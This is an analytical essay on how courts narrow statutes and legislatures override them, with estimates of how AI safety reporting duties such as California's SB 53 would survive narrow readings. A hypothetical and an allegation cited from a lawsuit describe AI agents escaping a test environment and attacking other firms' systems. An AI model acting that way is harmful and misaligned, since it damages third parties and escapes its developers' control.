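# How well AI safety rules can withstand narrow court readings: evidence from legislative overrides

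## How courts narrow a rule and how legislatures answer

A statute is a law passed by a legislature. In the United States, that may be Congress, for the whole country, or a state legislature such as California's. Many statutes leave the details to a specialised government agency, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, which issues binding rules called regulations. No drafter can settle every case in advance, so when two sides disagree about whether a rule covers what happened, a court decides what the words mean. Lawyers call this statutory interpretation.

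Courts sometimes adopt a *narrowing*, a reading that makes a rule cover fewer people, acts or remedies than its drafters or the responsible agency say it covers. A narrowing can be correct, since drafters sometimes write less than they meant. The legislature can answer with an *override*, a later statute that reverses or materially changes the result or the later effect of the court's reading. Courts then interpret the override too, so the exchange can run for several rounds. Duties on AI developers will go through the same process, so their drafters need some idea of how much of each duty will remain after ten years.

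### One duty, from enactment to override

Suppose that Congress passes an Act whose only sentence on incidents requires a developer to report to the agency, within 15 days of discovery, any serious safety incident involving a frontier model that it has deployed. A frontier model is a very capable general-purpose AI model. Current laws and bills define it mainly by the computing power used to train it, and the usual threshold is more than 10²⁶ computational operations, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The 15-day deadline matches the one in California's frontier AI statute, according to National Law Review, but the rest of the example is invented.

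The Act does not define "deployed". The agency issues a regulation under which a developer deploys a model as soon as anyone uses it, including the developer's own staff. Two years later, a company is testing an unreleased model when software agents running on it escape the test environment and damage another firm's servers. The company files no report. The agency fines the company, which argues in court that it never deployed the model because no customer could use it.

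The judges agree. In ordinary usage, they say, a company deploys a product by putting it out for others to use, and another section of the Act has the phrase "deployed to users". They reason that Congress would have mentioned internal testing if it had wanted reports about it, and they set aside that part of the regulation. Before 2024, a federal court would often have accepted the agency's reasonable reading of an unclear word, but the Supreme Court has since ended the *Chevron* doctrine, which required this deference.

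The court's reading of one word now puts every unreleased model outside the duty, which could be a large loss. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that July. It also alleges that OpenAI's models in development are far ahead of anything on the market.

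Congress now amends the Act so that, from 1 January, "deployed" includes use inside the developer's own organisation. That amendment is the override. A court might then narrow the override itself, which is a *re-narrowing*. For example, it might excuse a developer because the next incident happened during a training run, before anybody "used" the model. Or a trial judge who has missed the amendment might follow the old decision. A decision that courts keep citing or following after an override has displaced it is a *shadow precedent*.

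### What counts as an override

The standard American definition comes from Christiansen and Eskridge (2014), in *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011*. They count a statute as an override if it does any one of these things:

- It completely overrules the holding, as a later court would overrule a precedent it disliked. Congress does this in the example when it redefines "deployed".
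- It changes the result in some material way, so that the same case would now come out differently. Congress could leave "deployed" alone and add a separate duty to report incidents in internal tests. The court's reading of the word would survive, and the company would still have to report.
- It changes the consequences of the decision, so that the same case would come out the same way and later cases would not. Congress could exempt internal models up to the size of the one in the lawsuit and bring larger ones under the duty.

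The definition of an override excludes statutes that respond to constitutional or common-law rulings, and statutes that only codify a court's ruling. It is still broad, because it counts modest adjustments as well as full reversals. A drafter who wants a duty fully restored should therefore expect that to happen less often than any override count suggests.

Christiansen and Eskridge also distinguish two types of override. In a *restorative override*, Congress maintains that the court misread the statute and restores the earlier understanding, often one that an agency had applied until the court rejected it. The best-known example is the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which overrode as many as twelve Supreme Court decisions that had cut back protection against discrimination at work. An *updating override* changes policy without claiming that the court made a mistake. The Copyright Act of 1976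 and the Telecommunications Act of 1996 were large rewrites of this type that displaced many old decisions. Most overrides are updating ones. They often pass with support from both parties, whereas many restorative overrides split Congress along party lines.

For the reporting duty, a restorative override would be a short bill with a finding that the court had misread the Act. An updating override might be part of a general AI bill in 2038 that replaces "deployed" with a list of stages in a model's life, without mentioning the lawsuit. Updating overrides can come years or decades after the decision, and two in the study came centuries later. A duty to report within 15 days loses most of its value if correcting the court's reading takes that long.

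### Why a statute cannot undo a constitutional ruling

If a legislature disagrees with how a court interprets a statute, it can override that interpretation by changing the statute's wording. This does not work when a court holds a statute unconstitutional, because a new statute to the same effect would fail for the same reason. Only a constitutional amendment or a later court ruling can reverse such a decision. *Communication Breakdown* (2020), an article on how courts respond to overrides, says Congress can override a decision "so long as the judicial decision is not constitutional in nature".

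AI developers are already making constitutional arguments. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data, and xAI has sued to block it. According to Sokhansanj, xAI argues that the law violates the Fifth Amendment by forcing it to reveal trade secrets and the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. If xAI won on those grounds, California could pass a weaker disclosure requirement but not the same one again.

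Courts sometimes read a statute narrowly because a broad reading would raise constitutional doubts. Such a decision is formally about the statute, so the legislature may override it, but the override then raises the constitutional question the court avoided.

### Three quantities to estimate

How likely is it, then, that a duty will still be in force at the end of some period, say ten years? A drafter needs three estimates:

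- N, the chance that a court narrows the duty during the period.
- R, the chance that the legislature repairs it within a given time, if a court has narrowed it.
- H, the chance that the repair holds, meaning that courts follow it and do not re-narrow it, if the legislature has passed one.

The duty can reach the end in force by two routes. Either no court narrows it, which has probability 1 − N, or a court narrows it and a repair both comes and holds, which has probability N × R × H. Adding the two gives

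**chance that the duty is in force at the end = 1 − N(1 − RH)**

Suppose, with made-up values, that the chance of narrowing (N) is 0.4, the chance of repair (R) is 0.3, and the chance that courts obey the repair (H) is 0.6. The duty then survives with probability 1 − 0.4 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.6), or about 0.67. Without any chance of repair it would be 0.60, so overrides add only about seven percentage points. Better drafting that lowers N from 0.4 to 0.3 raises survival by about eight points, while raising R by 0.1 adds a little over two and raising H by 0.1 adds about one. Reducing N helps more than raising R by the same amount whenever H(N + R) is below 1, which is true unless narrowing, repair and obedience by the courts are all quite likely.

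The formula's most serious omission is probably the harm done between a ruling and its override. Overrides usually apply only to later events. *Communication Breakdown* points out that the old reading governs a dispute over events before the amendment took effect, even when the court decides it afterwards. If the ruling comes in 2029 and the override takes effect in 2033, developers may lawfully keep four years of internal incidents to themselves, and the duty still counts as a success under the formula. A drafter who cares about harm in those years has to estimate it separately.

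It also treats narrowing as all or nothing, although a court may remove anything from a small part of a duty to most of it. It leaves out other ways a duty can end, such as repeal, a constitutional ruling or *preemption*, the displacement of state law by federal law. Preemption is a current risk for state AI duties. In August 2026 the consultancy KPMG wrote that it was not yet clear whether the state AI safety laws would face a challenge under a federal executive order on AI. The three estimates also have to describe the same kind of dispute. An R averaged over copyright, tax and bankruptcy may be far off for a dispute about unreleased models.

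### When the narrow reading is the right one

The formula counts every narrowing as a loss, as a sponsor or an agency would. A judge has reason to disagree, since legislators vote on a text, and some vote for it because its reach is limited. Perhaps the sponsors of the invented Act left "deployed" undefined because the bill would have failed with a definition that covered internal testing. A court that read internal testing into the word would then be giving the sponsors something they could not win in Congress.

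The other main argument is that people should have fair notice of what a law demands before the state punishes them for breaking it. The penalties in AI statutes are large enough for this to matter. National Law Review puts the California penalty at up to $1 million per violation. Under the rule of lenity, an old principle of criminal law, courts read an unclear statute in the defendant's favour. Christiansen and Eskridge class lenity among the "override-inviting" canons, principles of interpretation that leave the next move to the legislature, and they think the practice of overriding helps to justify these canons. If a court has read a statute too narrowly, the legislature can override that reading in clear words, which gives everybody notice from then on.

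That defence depends on R. Where the legislature seldom answers, a court's invitation to override leaves the narrow reading in place in practice, and the people the duty was supposed to protect bear the harm from the unclear text. Lenity is also a rule of criminal law, while the California penalties are civil. A court worried about notice could take the milder step of cancelling the fine and keeping the broader reading for future cases.

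Still, developers are not the only ones who say AI duties are unclear. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the state's frontier AI law in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the legislature rewrote it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Courts do not accept every such objection. In the xAI case, the company argued that AB 2013 was too vague because it left "dataset" undefined. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the judge was not persuaded and noted that xAI seemed to use the word with ease throughout its own complaint.

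A drafter can check whether a developer reading the text for the first time would know that it covers internal tests. If the developer would not, a narrow ruling is partly the drafter's fault, and the edit that gives developers notice also lowers N.

### Which frontier AI safety laws exist

Three states had enacted frontier AI safety laws by October 2026, and only California's is in force, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) covers how California's law relates to New York's, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the New York law's final terms. The main accounts of the Illinois law are Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Congress has passed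 nothing comparable. Federal proposals include the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, and a Senate draft that Stan (2026) described in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Notable content | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Public safety frameworks; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Cooley; National Law Review |
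| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Close to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours and rulemaking power for a new state office | *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*; Future of Privacy Forum |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | First state law to require independent safety audits | Davis Wright Tremaine; Morrison Foerster |
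| Great American AI Act | Proposal (House discussion draft) | Similar duties, licensed outside verifiers, and a three-year bar on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development | Future of Privacy Forum |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Proposal | A duty of care, federal power to block unsafe models, and preemption of state AI laws | Stan |

In the European Union, duties on AI developers already apply under the AI Act.

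Courts have had almost no chance to interpret the three state laws. Two have not yet taken effect, and under California's SB 53 only the attorney general can sue over a failure to comply, which limits the number of cases. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that this might become the first test of the law, but OpenAI disputed the accusation and the group itself cannot sue. The caption of the attorney general's suit over the Hugging Face attack cites California's unfair competition statute and a public nuisance provision. A ruling on those general laws would be weak evidence of how judges will read a definition written for frontier models.

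The xAI litigation is a closer example, though it concerns a related statute and is at an early stage. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that on 5 March 2026 the court refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continues. The court found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The appeal is before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Open Markets Institute (2026), which has joined a brief on California's side, calls the appeal "one of the first federal appellate tests" of state transparency rules for AI.

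Much of what SB 53 requires is still undecided. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists choices California faces as it puts the law into practice, including which companies it should cover and how detailed their safety frameworks must be. These are the kind of questions about scope that end up in court.

So the estimates of N, R and H have to come from older fields such as civil rights and disability law, where courts narrowed statutes, Congress responded with new legislation, and other courts then had decades to apply it. This evidence fits AI rules only loosely, because the largest studies follow Congress and the Supreme Court, while the AI duties enacted so far in the United States are state law, so state legislatures would have to override any narrow readings.

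## Estimating the chance that Congress reverses a narrow reading

Until 1991, American law professors and political scientists generally assumed that Congress seldom overrode the Supreme Court's reading of a statute. To count the overrides, William Eskridge, a law professor, and his assistants read House and Senate committee reports on bills, picked out the Supreme Court's statutory decisions they mentioned, and checked whether the final law had changed the rule or the result. They found that Congress had overridden 121 decisions between 1967 and 1990, about five a year.

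Later counts disagree about how often Congress overrode the Court after 1990. Hasen (2013), in *End of the Dialogue?*, used Eskridge's method and found a steep fall in overrides. A year later, Christiansen and Eskridge added a second method. They looked up every Supreme Court decision since the mid-1960s in Westlaw, a legal database that flags decisions superseded by a later statute, and read the statutes it listed. About half of the flagged decisions turned out not to be overrides. Their total, which included the rest, was 275 overridden decisions for 1967 to 2011. Congress had overridden a few of these more than once, so there were 286 overrides in all.

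| Count | Period | Average overrides per two-year Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Hasen | 1975–1990 | 12 |
| | 1991–2000 | 5.8 |
| | 2001–2012 | 2.8 |
| Christiansen and Eskridge (decade totals divided by five) | 1970s | 13.6 |
| | 1980s | 15.0 |
| | 1990s | 20.8 |
| | 2000s | 5.6 |

On the larger count, the Congress of 1995–1996 overrode more decisions than any other, and the number of overrides fell after 1998. Every Congress from 1999 to 2011 still overrode at least three decisions. The counts for the last few years are probably a little low, because Westlaw has recently taken almost four years on average to flag an override. Christiansen and Eskridge checked this delay and concluded that it could not explain such a large drop.

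### Why the counts differ

The counts differ most for the years after the Civil Rights Act of 1991, where Hasen counted 35 overrides and Christiansen and Eskridge counted more than 100. *Conscious Congressional Overriding of the Supreme Court, Gridlock, and Partisan Politics* (Buatti and Hasen, 2015) attributes much of the gap to how an override is defined. Buatti and Hasen would count only "conscious" overrides, where the record shows that Congress had the court decision in mind. They argue that a statute that displaces a ruling by accident is less relevant to how Congress and the Court deal with each other. But they accepted 25 of the cases that the Westlaw search had found, which raises Hasen's count from 35 to about 60.

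Christiansen, Eskridge and Thypin-Bermeo replied in *The Conscious Congress* (2015) that an accidental override binds courts just as much as a deliberate one. They also rechecked the legislative record and found 62 overrides since the 1991 Act in which a committee report had analysed the overridden decision. If only deliberate overrides count, the two sides nearly agree on the total but disagree about some of the cases. For a 1996 statute that restricted prisoners' challenges to their convictions, Buatti and Hasen list three conscious overrides. *The Conscious Congress* counts 14 overrides and finds that committee reports had analysed the overridden decision in seven of them.

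The figure of sixty-two is probably too low. In 1995, Congress passed a statute under the title "Reversal of Adams Fruit Company, Inc. v. Barrett", but the committee reports contain no analysis of that decision. A sponsor may also leave a ruling unmentioned to avoid a fight over it.

The count of conscious overrides is the better guide for estimating R, the chance that the legislature repairs a narrowed duty, because sponsors can't rely on a rewrite that happens to displace the ruling. The calculation below starts from the larger count because it gives an upper limit and has better data on timing.

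### Why overrides became rarer

Hasen blames polarization for the decline in overrides. Senate rules usually require sixty votes to pass a law, so an override normally needs support from both parties, which has become harder to get. Hasen argues that the remaining overrides are of a rarer kind, passed by one party when it controls nearly all of the government. Republicans did this with the Military Commissions Act of 2006, which reversed a ruling on the rights of detained enemy combatants, and Democrats did it with the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act of 2009, which reversed a ruling on the deadline for pay discrimination claims.

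The timing does not fit this explanation well. Polarization rose sharply during the 1990s, the decade with the most overrides on the larger count. The Congress of 1995–1996 set the record for overrides even though its budget fight with President Clinton shut down the federal government.

Christiansen and Eskridge attribute the drop in overrides after 1998 to a change in Congress's agenda. After 2000, Congress gave more time to terrorism, tax cuts, health spending and trade, where courts play a small part, and less to fields such as bankruptcy and court procedure, where rulings accumulate. Of the decisions on the 19 federal laws that produced the most Supreme Court litigation, Congress overrode 23 in 1995–1996 alone and 12 in the dozen years after 1998. Christiansen and Eskridge had first suspected that Clinton's impeachment in 1998 exhausted the House Judiciary Committee, where many overrides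 begin, but the committee's output of bills did not fit that theory.

The agenda explanation fits the years up to 2010 better than polarization does. It also fits the finding that updating overrides fell the most, while Congress kept passing restorative ones, which are more partisan. Since Republicans took the House in 2011, polarization has looked more important, and Christiansen and colleagues accept that it may now block most overrides.

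The two explanations lead to different expectations for AI. If the agenda matters most, Congress has a fair chance of reversing a narrow reading of a federal AI statute that it reopens every few years. If polarization matters most and the duty has become a partisan issue, its supporters may have to wait until their party holds the House, the Senate and the presidency.

### Overrides since 2011

Buatti and Hasen report that the decline continued through 2014. Their critics wrote in 2015 that overrides really did appear to have fallen to almost none. Congress has passed some clear ones since. This list is partial:

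- The First Step Act of 2018 changed the rule in *Deal v. United States* (1993), under which prosecutors could stack long mandatory sentences for gun offences charged in a single case. The wait was 25 years.
- The Amy, Vicky, and Andy Act of 2018 changed how courts set restitution for victims of child sexual abuse images, four years after *Paroline v. United States* (2014).
- The Ending Forced Arbitration of Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment Act, signed in 2022, lets people take these claims to court even if they had agreed to private arbitration. Supreme Court rulings going back to 1991 had favoured enforcing such agreements.

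Only the restitution law came soon enough to have saved a duty with a planning horizon of ten years.

Christiansen and Eskridge also proposed a test. In *Vance v. Ball State University* (2013), the Supreme Court narrowed employers' liability for workplace harassment by deciding who counts as a "supervisor". The vote was five to four, the majority rejected the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's broader definition, and Justice Ginsburg's dissent asked Congress to correct the result. Christiansen and Eskridge wrote that the ruling should be vulnerable to an override, and that a failure to override it within the decade would point to a lasting decline in overrides. Congress did not override it in that time. *Vance* closely resembles the invented ruling on "deployed", since it also depended on how broadly to read one word.

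Voting rights provide weaker evidence in the same direction. According to Roll Call's *In Congress, a bipartisan annoyance with the Supreme Court* (2026), Democrats have struggled for more than a decade to find bipartisan support for a new Voting Rights Act. Their effort shows how long a well-organised campaign can stall, but it is not a failed statutory override, because the decision that prompted it, *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), was a constitutional ruling.

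### A crude repair rate

Turning a count of overrides into a rate requires the number of rulings that Congress could have overridden. Christiansen and Eskridge use a comparison set of 1,014 Supreme Court statutory decisions from 1984 to 2006, or about 44 a year. The set omits cases where no federal agency had offered a reading, but these are less than a tenth of the total.

The published totals are by decade, so the 1980s and 1990s represent the period before the drop, although 1999 belongs after it. Congress passed 179 overrides in those twenty years, about 9 a year, and 28 in the 2000s, or 2.8 a year. Dividing these rates by 44 rulings a year gives 20% and 6%. If the flow of rulings and the habits of Congress stayed constant, these would be the shares of rulings that Congress eventually overrides.

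Many of those repairs come too late. Half of all overrides arrived within about 4.6 years of the decision, but the mean wait was 11.4 years, because some of the decisions were very old. A lognormal curve, which is a common choice for waiting times with a long tail, puts about 52% of overrides within five years and 72% within ten if it has that median and mean. Multiplying the shares gives the chance of repair in time:

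| | 1980–1999 | 2000–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides per year | 9.0 | 2.8 |
| Share of rulings overridden sooner or later | 20% | 6% |
| Average chance of repair per year, over the first five years | 2% | 0.7% |
| Chance of repair within 5 years | 11% | 3% |
| Chance of repair within 10 years | 15% | 5% |

The 3% is probably too high for the 2000s, when the median wait for an override was nearly eight years. Counting only conscious overrides would lower it further. But Hasen notes that the Court has been deciding fewer statutory cases. If it issued fewer than 44 rulings a year in the 2000s, the true fall would be somewhat smaller than the table suggests.

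Restorative overrides, the kind a narrowed safety duty would need most, have declined less than overrides in general. About a fifth of the overridden decisions in the whole study were overridden this way, which would mean nearly two a year before the drop. In the 2000s, four statutes that Christiansen and Eskridge class as restorative, on voting rights, disability, equal pay and tobacco, account for eight of the 28 overrides. Restorative overrides thus fell by roughly half, while overrides in general fell by more than two-thirds, though the numbers are small.

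Restorative overrides also come sooner, after an average of 3.5 years, compared with 13.2 years for other overrides. A sponsor who has waited five years without one should therefore expect to wait much longer, probably until Congress rewrites that field of law more generally.

### Rulings that the counts leave out

All these figures are based on Supreme Court decisions, and the Court hears very few cases. Most narrow readings of an AI duty would come from trial courts and courts of appeals. Congress can more easily ignore a ruling that binds only one region, and opponents of an override can argue that legislators should wait for the appeal.

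Congress can still move quickly when the government and the industry want the same fix. In 2016 a federal appeals court in New York held that a warrant under the Stored Communications Act did not reach emails that Microsoft kept on a server in Ireland. In March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress changed the rule by passing the CLOUD Act, which the Justice Department and large technology companies supported. This override is one of the closest precedents for a dispute over technology, but a count of overridden Supreme Court decisions would not include it.

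The comparison set also includes rulings that read a statute broadly and rulings that nobody wanted to change, so Congress should be more likely than average to override a narrow reading that angers an agency. However, the average counts partial repairs as overrides, so it overstates the chance of a full reversal.

Overrides also come in clusters. The 286 overrides came from 166 statutes, and three of those statutes, on bankruptcy in 1978, civil rights in 1991 and prisoners' appeals in 1996, accounted for 36. The chance that Congress reverses any one ruling therefore varies widely from year to year. It may be close to zero until a large bill in the same field starts advancing through Congress, and then quite high for a few months.

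### Which rulings Congress overrides

Christiansen and Eskridge compared the overridden decisions with the Court's ordinary ones, and several features stood out.

| Feature of the ruling | Overridden decisions | Comparison decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Close vote (a majority of five or six justices, or a leading opinion with only four) | 49% | 40% |
| The federal government's reading lost | about 50% | about 30% |
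| The Court relied on the "plain meaning" of the text | over two-thirds | just under three-fifths |
| Wording elsewhere in the same Act was a deciding factor | over 40% | about 10% |
| Wording in other federal statutes was a deciding factor | just under 25% | about 8% |
| A majority or concurring opinion invited Congress to override | about 20% | about 2% |

The government's defeat matters because the losing agency then lobbies Congress. Federal agencies took an explicit position on just under three-quarters of the overrides and supported three-quarters of those. They bring rulings to Congress's attention, help draft the bill and testify for it. Outside groups seem to matter less at the litigation stage, since the number of *amicus* briefs, which people outside a case file to advise the court, made no measurable difference to the chance of an override.

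Congress is also more likely to override rulings that narrow regulation. The Court tends to read regulatory statutes cautiously, and Congress tends to respond with more regulation, whichever party is in charge. Tax and intellectual property are exceptions, because Congress often gives relief to taxpayers or trims the rights of owners in those areas.

Reliance on plain meaning is only modestly associated with being overridden. The association is much stronger for arguments that compare a word with wording elsewhere in the Act, which assume a consistency that congressional drafters often fail to achieve. But the overridden decisions also relied more than usual on legislative history, purpose and precedent, so they may just have been harder cases in which the judges needed every argument they could find.

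When a dissent strongly urged Congress to act, the median wait for an override was 1.5 years, compared with 5 years otherwise. The difference in average waits fell just short of statistical significance. Such a dissent may be a sign that the subject was already on Congress's agenda. Christiansen and Eskridge present all these patterns only as correlations.

Researchers have had trouble confirming that Congress overrides the decisions it dislikes. Hettinger and Zorn, in a study limited to decisions in the judiciary committees' fields, found no link between ideological disagreement and overrides. Uribe, Spriggs and Hansford later tested the idea in *The Influence of Congressional Preferences on Legislative Overrides of Supreme Court Decisions* (2014), using overrides from 1946 to 1990, including responses to constitutional rulings. They found that Congress does override decisions with which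 it disagrees ideologically, and that it is no less likely to do so when it can expect the Court to reject the new law.

The newer result fits common sense, but its data end before the drop in overrides. If the result still holds, the chance of reversal (R) depends heavily on who controls Congress when the court rules, which nobody drafting a duty today can know.

### A ruling against an AI safety agency

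Suppose the dispute over "deployed" reaches the Supreme Court. Five justices reject the agency's reading, relying on the phrase "deployed to users" in another section of the Act, and excuse the company from reporting its internal incident. The four dissenters ask Congress to step in. This ruling has nearly all the features that make an override more likely.

The 2000s override rate of 3% within five years is a reasonable starting point. Each feature of the case raises that estimate in proportion to how much more common the feature is among overridden decisions. The close vote multiplies it by about 1.2, the agency's loss by about 1.7, and the argument from wording elsewhere in the Act by about 4, which gives roughly 25% before any allowance for the dissent.

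That estimate is too high because the features overlap. When the justices disagree, they are often disagreeing about whether the agency was right. The multipliers also come mostly from decades when Congress often overrode the Court. Congress did not override *Vance*, which had several of the same features. A more defensible guess is about 10% within five years and 15% within ten, with a wide margin of error. Four factors specific to AI could change this estimate.

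An agency's defeat in court makes an override more likely only if the administration wants the duty restored. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Justice Department asked for the narrow reading of discrimination law that the Court adopted, and it then opposed an override. Congress passed an override in 1991, but it was much more modest than the overrides of decisions that the Department thought wrong. A president who dislikes reporting duties might likewise welcome a court defeat for the AI agency.

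Business groups have a poor record of blocking override bills once Congress takes them up, but Christiansen and Eskridge suspect that these groups stop Congress from considering many of the rulings they win. Federal pension law has produced much litigation and muddled rulings but almost no overrides, and Christiansen and Eskridge think this is because banks and unions offset each other's influence. AI developers and safety groups could reach the same stalemate. A civil rights movement has backed most restorative overrides, but the possible victims of a future AI incident have no comparable organisation.

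AI regulation resembles energy, telecommunications and environmental law, which are technical and have specialised agencies. Christiansen and Eskridge found no overrides in any of these fields between 1996 and the end of their study. They thought Congress had less need to act there because agencies usually won under *Chevron* and could often soften a defeat with a new regulation. Now that the Supreme Court has overruled *Chevron*, an AI agency will probably lose more often and be less able to soften its defeats with new regulations. It will need Congress more, but nothing suggests that Congress has become more willing to act.

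A large AI bill already in progress when the court rules would be the best reason for a higher estimate. A sponsor could add one sentence on "deployed" to a bill that will pass for other reasons. Without such a bill, Congress would have to make time for a separate fix.

Putting these values into the earlier formula shows that a drafter can't count on much help from Congress. The made-up R of 0.3 added about seven percentage points to the duty's chance of survival. With N and H unchanged, an R of 0.15 adds about four points, and an R of 0.05 adds about one.

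## Estimating repair by state legislatures and the European Union

Christiansen and Eskridge studied only Congress and the US Supreme Court. California's legislature would have to repair SB 53 if a court narrowed it, and the European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, would have to repair the AI Act after a narrow reading by the EU's Court of Justice. These bodies have different voting rules from Congress, so a guess of 10% to 15% for a federal repair may be far too high or too low for the duties that developers already face.

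Formally, a state can repair a statute more easily than Congress can. An ordinary California bill needs 41 of the 80 votes in the Assembly, 21 of the 40 in the Senate, and the governor's signature. New York and Illinois also pass ordinary bills by majority, and none of the three has an equivalent of the US Senate's sixty-vote threshold. Democrats have held the governorship and both houses in all three states since 2019, which removes most of the partisan deadlock that Hasen blames for the decline in congressional overrides.

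The governor is a more likely obstacle. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier frontier AI safety bill, and California's legislature has not reversed a governor's veto in more than forty years. A duty that voters enact by ballot initiative is even harder to repair, because the state constitution bars the legislature from amending such a statute without another popular vote unless the initiative allows it.

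### Evidence on state overrides

Nobody appears to have counted state overrides as Christiansen and Eskridge counted federal ones. The nearest evidence is indirect and comes from *Strange Bedfellows*, a study of health insurance and education policy in the states during the 1990s. The study found that the courts' ideology, their level of involvement in a field and the direction of their rulings influenced both the bills that legislators introduced and the laws they passed. State legislators evidently notice what their courts do, but they may respond by following the courts rather than overriding them, and the study does not give a rate of reversal.

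Individual cases show what a state repair can look like. In 2010 a worker named Rope told his employer, Auto-Chlor, that he would need time off to donate a kidney to his sister. The company fired him two days before a new law on leave for organ donors took effect. Rope sued, partly under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, which forbids retaliation against workers who have "opposed" practices it bans. In October 2013 the state Court of Appeal held that a worker who merely asks for an accommodation has not opposed anything. Rope could continue with other claims, but workers had lost part of their protection against retaliation.

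The legislature responded with AB 987, which the governor signed in July 2015, 21 months after the ruling. The law made the request itself a protected act, whether or not the employer grants it. In the bill's findings, the legislature named *Rope v. Auto-Chlor* as the interpretation it was overriding, which makes this a restorative override in the terms used for Congress. The law took effect five and a half months after it was signed. In the meantime, a second appeal court had followed *Rope*.

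California's Song-Beverly Credit Card Act restricts the personal information that a shop may demand from a customer who pays by card. In *Apple v. Superior Court* (2013), the state Supreme Court held by four votes to three that the restriction did not cover downloads bought online. The majority reasoned that the legislature had written the rule before online commerce and had assumed that a seller could inspect the card, and it left any extension to the legislature. A bill to extend the rule, SB 383, never became law.

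Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but *Apple* is the closer match for AI because it concerned an old text and a new technology. The vote was close and the court pointed to the legislature, both of which made federal overrides more likely, but the repair still failed. A reasonable working value for a state's R over ten years might be 0.3, twice the federal guess. This value is based on the voting rules and party control, and a drafter should be ready to revise it substantially in either direction.

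According to the Future of Privacy Forum, SB 53 requires periodic recommendations on whether to update its definitions, as the House's Great American AI Act would. The recommendations are annual, and the first is due by 1 January 2027. They should help with repair because, if a court narrows a definition, the legislature will receive official recommendations within about a year and have an occasion to reconsider the text.

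### How state courts treat an agency's reading

The chance that a court will narrow a law also differs between state and federal law. The US Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) by interpreting the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies, so the decision does not bind state courts reading state statutes. State courts follow their own rules on deference to agencies, and these rules differ among the three states with frontier AI laws.

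How much California courts defer to an agency depends on the kind of reading it has produced. Under *Yamaha Corp. v. State Board of Equalization* (1998), when an agency issues a regulation under lawmaking power from the legislature, judges ask only whether the regulation falls within that power and is reasonably necessary to the statute's purpose. They give an agency's opinion about what a statute means only as much weight as they think it deserves, given the agency's expertise, care and consistency over time. In 2025 the state Supreme Court applied this approach to the Public Utilities Commission as well, after a lower court had deferred more heavily to the commission's reading of a solar power statute.

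New York courts generally accept an agency's rational reading of a statute when the answer depends on technical knowledge or on how an industry works. They decide for themselves when the question is one of "pure statutory reading", in the words of *Kurcsics v. Merchants Mutual Insurance* (1980). In a dispute over "deployed", the state's new AI office and the developer would therefore disagree about whether the word is a technical term, as the office would claim, or plain English. New York also limits which questions agencies may decide at all. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), its highest court struck down indoor smoking rules because a health agency had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature.

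Of the three, Illinois probably defers most to agencies. Its courts interpret statutes afresh, but if the text is ambiguous they give "substantial weight and deference" to the responsible agency's reading. That formula goes back at least to *Illinois Consolidated Telephone Co. v. Illinois Commerce Commission* (1983). A developer's lawyers would therefore concentrate on showing that the text is clear.

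None of this helps if no agency has issued an interpretation. New York's statute authorizes rulemaking. SB 53 mainly relies on the attorney general to enforce the text as it stands, and a prosecutor's position in a lawsuit carries much less weight than a regulation.

Developers can also bring these disputes in federal court, as xAI did with California's training-data law, AB 2013. Federal judges must read a state statute as the state's highest court would, but state courts can reject their reading. A narrow ruling from a federal judge is therefore less final than one from the state's supreme court, because state courts can correct it in a later case without new legislation.

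### Who can amend the EU AI Act

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. Amending it normally requires a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, and agreement from both the European Parliament and the Council. The Council acts by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of member states (15 of 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Four countries can block a proposal if they represent more than 35% of the population. If the Commission objects to a change the Council wants to make to its proposal, the Council must be unanimous to adopt that change.

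The Commission can alter some parts of the Act without this procedure. For example, it may add uses of AI to the list of high-risk systems or change the computing threshold above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Parliament and the Council have three months to object. If a court narrowed one of these parts, the Commission might repair it within a year. The Commission cannot change most of the Act's definitions this way, and its guidelines on what they mean do not bind the Court of Justice.

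Recent changes suggest that the full procedure can also move quickly. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026, and Parliament and the Council agreed to a delay less than a year later, in 2026. But that amendment gave companies relief, and a fixed deadline forced the institutions to hurry. An override that restored a burden on companies would lack both the appeal of relief and the pressure of a deadline.

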